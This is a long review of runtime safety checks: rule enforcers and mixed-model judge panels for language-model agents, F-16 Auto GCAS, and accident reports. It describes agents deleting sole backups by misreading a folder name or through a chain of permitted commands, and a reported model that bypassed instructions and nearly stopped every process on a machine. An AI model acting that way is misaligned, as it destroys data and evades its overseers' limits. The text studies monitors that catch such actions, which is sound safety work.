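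The overall effect depends on how often the obstacle and lane detectors fail together. If each fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 1,000,000 encounters. If glare causes half of the missed obstacles and also hides the lane markings, both fail in 1 of 2,000. In the test system, both outputs came from one end-to-end network using the same camera and laser data. Bansal and colleagues assumed that the lanes were correct and injected only missed obstacles, so the experiments provide little evidence about joint failures. Repeating the first experiment with false lane boundaries would measure the added risk.

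### How a rule enforcer checks an agent's commands

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling tools, such as a file system or a database. Suppose the warehouse company uses such an agent to maintain its order database. A rule enforcer sits between the agent and its tools. It works in four steps:

- **Intercept.** The agent proposes to delete everything in a folder called "active" on the backup disk. The enforcer holds the command before it reaches the disk.
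- **Trigger.** The enforcer looks up the rules for this kind of command. One rule applies to every deletion.
- **Condition.** It tests the details. Is the folder on the backup disk, and does another working backup exist?
- **Decision.** It permits the deletion, blocks it, asks a person, or substitutes a milder action, such as moving the files to a holding folder for a week.

A rule enforcer, unlike a shield on a hardware controller, can usually make the agent wait while the enforcer queries the database or asks the administrator.

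*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space and issues a command to delete a folder of "active" backups. The agent takes "active" to mean that the backups are still being compiled, but the folder contains the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent has permission to delete files and the command is well formed, so a rule that checks only those two things would allow the deletion.

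Even a rule written for this hazard can test the wrong condition. He and Yu give a sample request to delete old backup files. Its condition has a name that means active restore points exist, but it counts the storage volumes labelled as backups. Deleting every file on a volume leaves the volume in place, so the condition would still be true after the last backup was deleted. The nuclear robot's warning rule had the same kind of error.

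### Fixed rules and model judges

A second language model can judge a command by its likely purpose and effects, so no one has to write a rule for each hazard. He and Yu compared four checkers on invented changes to cloud infrastructure, some modelled on public incidents. The main test used 120 unsafe changes and 250 safe ones, with five trials of each.

The first checker was a set of fixed, hand-written rules that blocked, for example, public access to administrative ports and the deletion of a storage volume without a backup tag. In the second, the model that proposed a change also reviewed it. The third was a panel of judges that all used the same model.

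The fourth was He and Yu's own proposal, a mixed panel of judges with different models and different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Riskier changes go to more judges, up to seven. Votes from judges with a better record carry more weight, and judges in some roles can veto a change. The judges can only read and vote. A separate gate carries out a change if the signed votes meet the required threshold.

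The last column of the table is a calculation for a company where 1 proposed change in 1,000 is unsafe.

| Checker | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected | Share of rejections that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Review by the proposing model | 18.5% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

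In the test, about 94% of the mixed panel's rejections were correct, because about a third of the changes were unsafe. Where unsafe changes are rare, the panel would still miss very few hazards, but almost all its rejections would block safe changes.

The fixed rules did worst at catching unsafe changes, but they also had the least information. They could read only the structured request and its labels, while the judges could also read the agent's evidence and parts of the system's state. One rule, for instance, allowed an agent to delete a database table if its request named a backup, even if the agent was wrong that the backup existed. He and Yu decided which changes were unsafe by applying deterministic tests to the full state, so fixed rules with the same access could in principle have made no errors. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against rules that cannot inspect the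 system than against fixed rules in general.

The single-model panel did no better than the proposing model did when reviewing its own work. This fits Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. However, some of the difference between the single-model and mixed panels may come from stronger judges, because the single-model panel used a compact, fast model and the mixed panel's pool also included two frontier models.

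Much of the benefit also came from telling each judge what to look for. When He and Yu replaced the specialised roles with generic ones, the mixed panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones. However, the researchers wrote both the role instructions and the scenarios. For example, one role reviews backups, and several kinds of unsafe change involve losing them. The panel would probably do worse on hazards its designers had not thought of.

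He and Yu also simulated the effect of more correlated errors among the judges. The mixed panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes when the errors were uncorrelated and 8.4% when they were fully correlated. Models from different companies may still share training data, so the true correlation could change whenever a company updates its model. The researchers therefore advise treating their measurements as temporary.

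The 0.3% error rate corresponds to about 2 of 600 trials, but those trials cover only 120 different unsafe changes. Even a perfect score on 120 changes would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2.5%. The result for the fixed rules is also odd. A fixed rule gives the same answer in all five trials, so its error rate should correspond to a whole number of changes, but the paper reports 34.7%, which falls between 41 errors (34.2%) and 42 (35.0%). The margin of error for this result is also about half as wide as 120 changes would normally justify. These problems would not alter the ranking, but they are reasons to wait for an independent test.

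The mixed panel took a median of 1.45 seconds with two judges and 4.12 seconds with seven. Either delay is acceptable for a database change but far too long for steering a robot. He and Yu compare these times with a median of 12 minutes for human review, which they assumed rather than measured.

The system may change before the judges finish voting. Each vote therefore includes the value of a counter that increases with every change to the infrastructure, and the gate rejects votes with an old value. This prevents the gate from applying an approval to a state the judges never examined. On a busy system, however, approvals could often expire before anyone can use them, so He and Yu suggest separate counters for different groups of resources.

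A fixed rule is fast, gives the same answer every time, and cannot be persuaded by a plausible explanation, so it works well for blocking commands that are never acceptable. A panel of judges is more useful when the answer depends on context, provided that someone keeps measuring its errors.

### A harmful sequence of permitted commands

Checking commands one at a time can miss harm that several commands cause together. Suppose the warehouse company makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. A rule forbids the agent to delete backup files. The disk is almost full, and the agent takes three steps:

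1. It pauses the nightly backups so that they stop using space.
2. It reduces the time for which the system keeps backups from 30 days to one.
3. Two days later, it runs the standard cleanup job.

The cleanup job deletes every backup more than a day old. No newer ones exist, so the company loses them all. The rule would have blocked a direct command to delete the files, but it permits pausing backups, changing a setting and running an approved job.

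A rule with memory can prevent this. The enforcer records that backups have stopped and forbids cleanup until they resume. The requirement is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it exactly. But someone has to think of the combination first, and with 40 permitted commands there are 64,000 possible sequences of three.

A predictive monitor estimates what is likely to happen from the current state. Engineers describe the system with a small number of states and use records or simulations of the agent to estimate how often each state follows another. Suppose that after step 2 in this example, with backups paused and a one-day limit, the agent next runs the cleanup job 20% of the time and restores the backups 30% of the time. In the other 50% of cases, it does something unrelated and stays in the same state. The chance that it runs the cleanup job before restoring the backups is then 0.2/(1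 − 0.5), or 40%.

If the monitor prompts a person whenever the risk exceeds 10%, it will do so after step 2, while all the backups still exist. It would also react if the agent reached the same state by a route that nobody had written a rule for. However, 60% of these interventions are needless, because the agent would have restored the backups without help.

The prediction depends on which states the engineers choose. If they leave out the setting for how long backups are kept, the dangerous state looks like an ordinary one. The percentages also describe a particular agent, and a new language model might run the cleanup job more often, just as Terrosi and colleagues' driving monitor became less effective when its controller changed. Because lost backups should be rare in real records, the engineers would need to simulate many of them.

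### Which guarantees carry over from physical control

Some guarantees work for software agents much as they do for robots. He and Yu prove that no change can take effect without a valid approval, provided every command must pass through the gate and the gate's keys are secure. Nesti and colleagues apply the same principle by giving only the trusted part of the chip access to the motors. Both guarantees still hold if the decision-maker is replaced. Rules that forbid particular commands also carry over from robots to software agents.

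The guarantee that a safe action will always remain is much harder to transfer to software commands. The water tank's shield could provide it because the level never rises by more than 2 in a step. Engineers rarely have such a limit for a software command. Shutting down a server may do nothing, or it may stop a service through a dependency that nobody recorded. Without a model of these effects, engineers cannot calculate a recoverable region. Therefore, He and Yu do not claim that every approved change is safe. They prove process correctness and rely on their experiment for evidence about outcomes.

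The usual fallback for a software agent is to block the command and leave everything as it is. This is often safer than stopping a vehicle, because most software tasks can wait, but it is not always enough. If a disk is 95% full and fills by another 1% every hour, blocking the cleanup leaves five hours to add storage or find another fix before the database runs out of space.

Building an explicit model of the environment can recover more of the guarantees. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots and vehicles that use large general-purpose models. The general-purpose model helps describe objects, their relations and their constraints in a form that other programs can check. It can also draft specifications, but independent tools must check them, and a verified controller is the fallback.

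Zheng and colleagues accept that such descriptions will be incomplete in open environments and will contain perception errors. They therefore want each component to be able to report that something is unknown, along with its evidence and confidence. For the warehouse database, an enforcer could then distinguish a backup that someone has successfully restored from one that is only listed, and refer the second to a person. He and Yu's collection includes 40 changes with too little information to classify as safe or unsafe. These would be a good test of this ability, but the main results exclude them.

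## Service records, surveys of practice and approval rules

Most of the experiments so far lasted hours or days, and the researchers chose the hazards. In regular service, a checking layer is exposed for years to hazards that nobody selected. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, probably has the fullest public record of such service. It checks a human pilot, not adaptive software, and its rules stay fixed during flight. Its record is still useful because it covers an automatic override that must act within seconds and that its users can switch off.

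### How Auto GCAS decides when to pull up

Hard turns can make a fighter pilot lose consciousness, and flying in cloud or darkness can leave a pilot unsure which way is up. In either case, a working aircraft may fly into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to and a disoriented one may respond to wrongly (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*).

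The project's manager at NASA set out the method in a presentation, Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The system repeats four steps throughout the flight:

- **Predict the recovery.** The computer calculates the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began after a short delay. The aircraft continues its present motion during the delay, then rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and climbs away. The calculation includes the aircraft's mass, external load and available thrust.
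- **Scan the terrain.** The computer reads ground heights from a stored digital map and keeps only the greatest height at each distance. A hill slightly to one side therefore counts as if it were straight ahead.
- **Compare.** The computer checks whether the predicted recovery would clear this profile, with an allowance for errors.
- **Recover.** At the last moment when the recovery would still work, the autopilot takes control and flies it. The pilot then gets control back.

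As in the Simplex architecture, the monitor only has to check whether the fallback would still work if it started slightly later, so its prediction does not depend on what the pilot intends to do.

The system cannot use a fixed trigger height because the height needed to recover depends on the dive angle. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second, needs one second to roll level and then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, so the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of roughly 200² ÷ (4 × 9.8) = 1,020 metres. In a 30° dive it loses 100 metres during the roll and 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) = 137 metres during the pull-up, or about 240 metres. In a 60° dive it loses about 680 metres. A trigger at 700 metres would just save the aircraft in the steep dive, but in the shallow one the system would take control more than four seconds too early.

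Skoog's team therefore measured performance in time instead of distance. The "available reaction time" is how much longer the recovery could be delayed and still succeed. In test flights towards mountains, the crews began with at least four seconds available and worked down to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they became uncomfortable.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

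The designers ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off if it impedes them, which would leave them without its protection.

Some of the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list follow directly from this ranking. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. Each of these requirements prevents some harmful or needless interventions but leaves the aircraft unprotected against some hazards.

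To find out when an intervention counts as needless, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own limit of comfort. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues call the result a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots would no longer object to a recovery and the last moment when one would clear the ground.

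Suppose the budget is 1.5 seconds. In the 30° dive, the aircraft descends 100 metres per second, so a 50-metre error in the terrain map uses up half a second of the budget. Navigation and autopilot errors use up more. If the total exceeds 1.5 seconds, the system must either intervene earlier than pilots would accept or risk letting the aircraft hit the ground. Better data can therefore reduce missed hazards and needless interventions at the same time.

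Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests, the familiar recovery manoeuvre, and two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches. They were experimental test pilots with long experience of the system, so squadron pilots might have answered differently.

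### Aircraft and pilots saved

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Within four months it had saved two pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the first case, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing dive just before it would have hit the ground. Popular Science describes two later cases where the pilots lost consciousness. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to complete it.

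The totals vary by source. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s. None of these pages dates its total, and the differences may reflect when each organisation counted.

These are good results, but to calculate a success rate, analysts would also need to know about every case in which an equipped aircraft was about to hit the ground and the system did not prevent it. Even with no such cases, 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 22%.

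The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design figure, based on past accidents that the system should have been able to prevent. The service record is consistent with that figure but far too small to confirm it. An analyst would need about 150 saves in a row to show with 95% confidence that the system prevents at least 98% of crashes.

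Other air forces have found the evidence strong enough to plan their own Auto GCAS installations. Taiwan planned to start upgrading its F-16Vs in July 2026 and finish the whole fleet before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). One of its jets disappeared during training in January 2026, but Taiwan had not yet installed the system, so that loss is not a failure of Auto GCAS. Israel also plans to fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

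### Needless interventions

The published totals of saves come without a matching total of needless pull-ups, so they cannot be used to judge how well the designers met their second rule in service. Some indirect evidence comes from Edwards Air Force Base, which reports that engineers adjusted the path predictions, recoveries and height margins to protect pilots in more situations and reduce needless activations. They made these changes after the 2010 flight tests, which included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries.

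*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports both kinds of error for a different ground-collision system, which is part of a NASA software architecture. The system prevented 98.5% of collisions in simulations of more than 60,000 conditions. Using records of more than 8,000 real flights, the researchers calculated that it would have taken control unnecessarily at least once on over 30% of them.

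That is more than 2,400 affected flights in roughly 3,000 hours of flying, or about one every hour and a quarter. Many of the activations were near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose. Few pilots would leave this system on, although its protection rate alone makes it look about as good as the F-16's.

### A loss in South Korea

On 6 May 2023, an F-16 took off into cloud from Osan Air Base in South Korea. About 11 seconds later, part of its electrical power failed. The main display kept showing a horizon, but the horizon was false and the display gave no sign of a fault. The pilot became disoriented, descended until he was too low to recover, and ejected with minor injuries. The aircraft was destroyed less than three minutes after take-off.

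Auto GCAS is designed to prevent this kind of accident, but the power failure had cut off its navigation data. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* concludes that the system had recorded a fault and therefore did not operate. The manual version, which lets a disoriented pilot request a recovery, was also unavailable. The aircraft had recorded a similar fault nine days earlier, and technicians had replaced the batteries in its navigation unit. The board found no evidence that this earlier fault had contributed to the accident.

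Auto GCAS correctly followed its first rule by not acting without reliable navigation data, but the system as a whole still failed.

The accident is also a real case of two layers failing together, because a single power failure both disoriented the pilot and disabled Auto GCAS. Giving Auto GCAS its own power supply and attitude sensor would reduce this dependence but add weight and maintenance.

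### What the record implies for adaptive software

The argument for applying this evidence to software is that Auto GCAS does not model the pilot's reasoning. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that the same principle can be used to supervise complex flight controllers whose safety is hard to verify. If a learned controller replaced the pilot, the terrain and the recovery physics would be the same, so the check would need no new theory.

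Pilots also learn, and Lyons and colleagues warn that those who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively or use the arrows on the display to fly closer to the ground. The system might then have to perform harder recoveries than those it was tested on. Terrosi and colleagues found a similar problem with a driving monitor whose controller continued to train.

However, a pilot seldom needs rescuing. If the system actually fails in 2% of dangerous situations, we would expect 0.24 crashes in 12 such situations, but about 20 if a badly trained controller caused 1,000 of them. The good record therefore depends partly on the pilots' skill and does not apply to a controller that creates hazards more often.

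The record also provides little evidence about adaptations that change the aircraft itself. Auto GCAS can account for a different load because its designers included mass and configuration in the prediction. If an adaptation changed how the aircraft rolled or limited how hard it could pull up, the predicted recovery would be wrong, just as a heavier load invalidated the warehouse robot's recoverable region.

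### A monitor on a long-running AI model

AI developers have begun monitoring their own agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work alone on a problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

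The company built new tests from the failures it had observed and trained the model further, partly to improve its recall of instructions during long tasks. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

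OpenAI monitors sequences of steps because each step can look acceptable when the overall result is not, as when an agent loses a company's backups through a series of permitted commands. After a pause, the person who decides whether to continue is also the one who wants the task finished. If most alerts are false, users may also get into the habit of approving everything.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying "a small set" of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The company reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and that it judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. An assessor who graded hazards by what could have happened might have rated that miss as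 more serious.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and the account gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of replays. Even if there were 30 replays with no serious misses, the true rate of serious misses could still be almost 10%. OpenAI acknowledges that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so a replay that raised no alarm may not have tested the monitor. The cases also came from failures the company already knew about, which makes them an easier test than new ones.

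OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but the company had retrained the model and added the monitor together, so the result does not show how much the monitor contributed. Any violation the monitor missed would also be absent from the record unless someone found it another way. The monitor's first version interrupted users more than necessary, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since. Each adjustment could change how many hazards the monitor misses, so the company would have to repeat the replays to keep the results up to date.

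### What practitioners report

Auto GCAS and OpenAI's monitor are two conspicuous cases. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2023), a survey by Weyns and 15 co-authors, is probably the largest study of ordinary practice. It received 184 valid responses from practitioners in 21 countries, a little over half of whom had worked on self-adaptive systems. The questions covered why companies use self-adaptation, how they build it, and what difficulties and risks they face.

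The results show that self-adaptation is used in industry, but not how common it is, because people who already work with it are more likely to answer such a survey. The term also covers very different systems. Typical applications include cloud services that add computing capacity when demand rises. An operator can learn to trust such a service by watching it for a few weeks, because a mistake usually only wastes money or slows the service, and is easy to reverse. A few weeks of observation would not justify trust in a robot that changes its own speed limit near people.

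Another weakness of survey answers about trust is that they record what gives practitioners confidence, which may differ from what makes a system safe. An engineer who has seen a system adapt correctly 500 times may reasonably feel sure of it. But if each adaptation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, there is a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous ones in 500. Approvers therefore need evidence that does not depend on the confidence of the system's builders.

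### Approving a system that will change

An approver normally examines one version of a system. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) points out that a system that learns in service also needs regular retesting and some forecast of what it might become. Regulators have dealt with this in three ways: approving a fixed boundary around the changing part, requiring the system to stay the same between approvals, or approving a limited set of changes in advance.

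The 2021 edition of ASTM International's F3269, a voluntary standard for runtime assurance on aircraft, describes an arrangement much like Simplex. Developers concentrate their evidence on the monitor, the switch and the fallback (the "recovery function" in the standard's terms) instead of on the complex function that these parts guard.

This suits a controller that changes. To get approval, a developer who follows the standard must still convince the aviation authority that the monitor covers the relevant hazards on a particular aircraft, and that the monitor's assumptions hold for every version of the controller.

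The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Engineers can test a frozen version and treat each update as a new version, but learning AI needs assurance that continues during operation. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, and manufacturers cannot get a learning system approved under it.

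Similarly, 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight, but only if the learning takes place before operation. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, as a step from guidance towards formal rules.

If these authorities regulated the warehouse robot, its nightly retraining would be the main obstacle to approval. The company could instead collect data every night, train a new energy model once a month, test it, and install it on all the robots. The robots would respond more slowly to ageing batteries, but engineers would know which version was running and could go back to the previous one.

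The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a limited set of later changes to a medical device together with the device itself. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A change that follows the approved plan does not need a new submission.

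For example, a plan for software that detects bleeding on brain scans might permit retraining on images from new scanners, but require each new version to detect at least 95% of bleeds in a set of test scans before it goes into use. Adding tumour detection would need a separate submission, because the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

Frequent updates make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass such a test by luck. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing and the manufacturer tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the results are independent. A protocol for frequent retraining therefore needs fresh test data or a stricter limit. It also needs a rule for withdrawing a version that performs badly in use.

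The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider specified a change in advance and documented it for the initial assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Providers must also monitor the system after release and reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. It leaves most requirements for civil aircraft to aviation law.

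| Rule or position | Who provides the evidence | What they must show | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Aircraft developer | The monitor and recovery function keep the complex function within safe limits | Before approval, and again if a change affects the assumptions |
| FAA roadmap | Developer, using methods the FAA is still working out | For learned AI, that the frozen version is safe | Before each new version |
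| EASA guidance | Applicant for approval | The trained model is trustworthy for its stated use | Before operation, with learning complete |
| FDA change control plan | Device manufacturer | Planned changes, and the method for testing them, keep the device safe and effective | Before approval, then a test for each change |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | The system and its planned changes meet the Act's requirements | Before release, with monitoring afterwards |

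In all five cases, the developer bears most of the burden, and most of the evidence has to exist before the change takes effect. A change control plan comes closest to self-adaptation, because someone approves the procedure for changing the system as well as its present state. ENTRUST gathers evidence for each new configuration before installing it, so its assurance case would fit such a plan fairly well if the approver also accepted the model behind the evidence.

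A plan's value depends on how well it describes the conditions in which the system will operate. Leahy and colleagues propose that a learning system should estimate how far a change has weakened its original verification and warn users when it has become less reliable. The scan-reading software, for example, could detect images from an unfamiliar scanner and withhold a result. The manufacturer would still have to test how often the software missed such images, because it would then give results that its approved tests did not cover.

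## Accident reports on protective layers

Accident investigators can often reconstruct, to within a fraction of a second, the inputs a protective layer received and how it responded. In the four cases below, protective layers either caused harm or failed to prevent it, usually while working as their designers intended.

### Qantas flight 72: a gap in a filter

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces this to two functions that protect the aircraft from a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Both functions lower the nose when this angle, called the angle of attack, gets too high.

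Three units on the aircraft measure the angle of attack. The computers compare the units' values 25 times a second, and if one differs too much from the middle value for more than a second, they reject that unit for the rest of the flight. For most measurements, the computers use the middle value. For the angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2, because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sit close together. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong too.

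A single false value can distort an average, so the designers added a filter:

1. If unit 1 or 2 departs from the middle value, the computers hold the last good angle for 1.2 seconds.
2. When the 1.2 seconds end, they accept the next average without comparing it with the third unit or limiting how far it can jump.
3. They then return to normal operation, in which the angle they use can change only gradually.

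On this flight, unit 1 began sending brief false values labelled as valid. The true angle was about 2.3°. One false value started the 1.2-second hold, and another, of 50.6°, was present when the hold ended. Each lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. The computers averaged 50.6° and 2.3° and used 26°. The limit on how fast the value could change, which normally reduces the effect of errors, then slowed the return to the correct angle.

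The two protections together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10°. For just under two seconds, the pilots' commands had no effect on the pitch. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

The computers worked as designed. Airbus had assumed that the design could withstand any fault in a single unit, but the ATSB found no evidence that the specification stated this. The failure rate, one such event in 28 million flight hours, was also within the range that certification guidance allowed for a "hazardous" failure, the category below "catastrophic".

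At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

Eight days later, Airbus told crews to switch off any unit that showed this kind of fault. When the fault recurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate.

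A proof that the computers responded correctly to the angle they were using would have held throughout, because an aircraft at 26° should lower its nose. A proof about the filter would have been more useful, for example that a fault in one unit never causes a nose-down command. The ATSB thinks the designers could probably have found the gap by systematically trying all types of input in each mode, especially at the change from one mode to another. A model checker can do this kind of search, but only for the inputs its model allows. If engineers had modelled a faulty unit as drifting steadily, a fault the filter handled well, the proof would have succeeded without revealing the gap.

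More copies of the same layer would not have helped. After the first pitch-down, an internal monitor detected a mismatch and took pitch control away from computer 1. Computer 2, which used the same method and relied on the same faulty unit, then commanded the second pitch-down.

The ATSB mentions a different kind of check that could have worked, which is to compare the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. If the nose is 2° above the horizon and the angle of attack is 26°, the aircraft must be descending along a 24° slope. At cruising speed it would lose about 100 metres of altitude per second, and the altitude readings from the other two units would have shown that this was not happening.

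Airbus introduced the gap while trying to make the aircraft safer. It had redesigned the filter after finding a problem in flight tests, and it tested the new version against that problem and earlier test cases. A self-adaptive system that checks each change only against known failures could make the same mistake.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: too much power on one sensor

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also responded to a high angle of attack. Boeing added it to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail.

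The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor was faulty. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, the aircraft had shown similar problems on its previous flight. That flight's crew filed an incomplete defect report, and nobody corrected the fault.

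MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, false sensor data triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists the software's reliance on a single sensor among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report. This reliance was part of the design, so the software behaved as intended on a false input. The investigators also found problems with maintenance and pilot training.

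Investigators disagreed about the cause of the second crash. The only probable cause given in the Ethiopian report, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, is repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to false data. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the report should also have named the crew's handling of the emergency as a cause. NTSB (2023) repeats its complaint that the investigation paid too little attention to human performance.

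The dispute matters for safety arguments because a designer may count the pilots as the layer that corrects a faulty automatic function. Pilots can do that only if they recognise the fault in time. KNKT's summary calls MCAS "undisclosed", and a crew would have difficulty diagnosing a function it had not been told about.

Aviation authorities grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots always have enough control to overcome it.

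As with the A330, a proof that MCAS responded correctly to its input could have been valid on both flights. Its repeated activation is a separate fault, which a proof about single activations would not cover. Each activation may be a reasonable response to a high reading, but several in a row move the stabiliser further than the pilots can correct. To rule this out, engineers would have to set a limit on the total movement and prove that MCAS stays within it.

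A second sensor would have been enough here, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the function can switch off when the two sensors disagree.

The A330's protections also had tighter limits. Below 500 feet, for example, its stall protection activated only after the high angle had lasted two seconds. The computers reject a unit after one second of false readings, so brief false values from one unit could not trigger the protection near the ground. Flight 72 lost about 690 feet from 37,000 feet and recovered, whereas both MAX aircraft were in trouble soon after take-off, with much less height in which to recover.

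### The Uber test car in Tempe: a checker switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes three layers that might have prevented the crash: emergency braking in Uber's software, Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, and a human operator in the driver's seat.

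Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it treated her as a new object.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
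| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, the software plans to slow gradually, and the operator gets an alert |

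Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software only slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

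The car therefore met its specification. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Removing the delay alone might not have saved her. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 miles per hour. Immediate braking at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. The larger loss was the four seconds when the software had detected her but did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

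Volvo's system was off because Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two sources.

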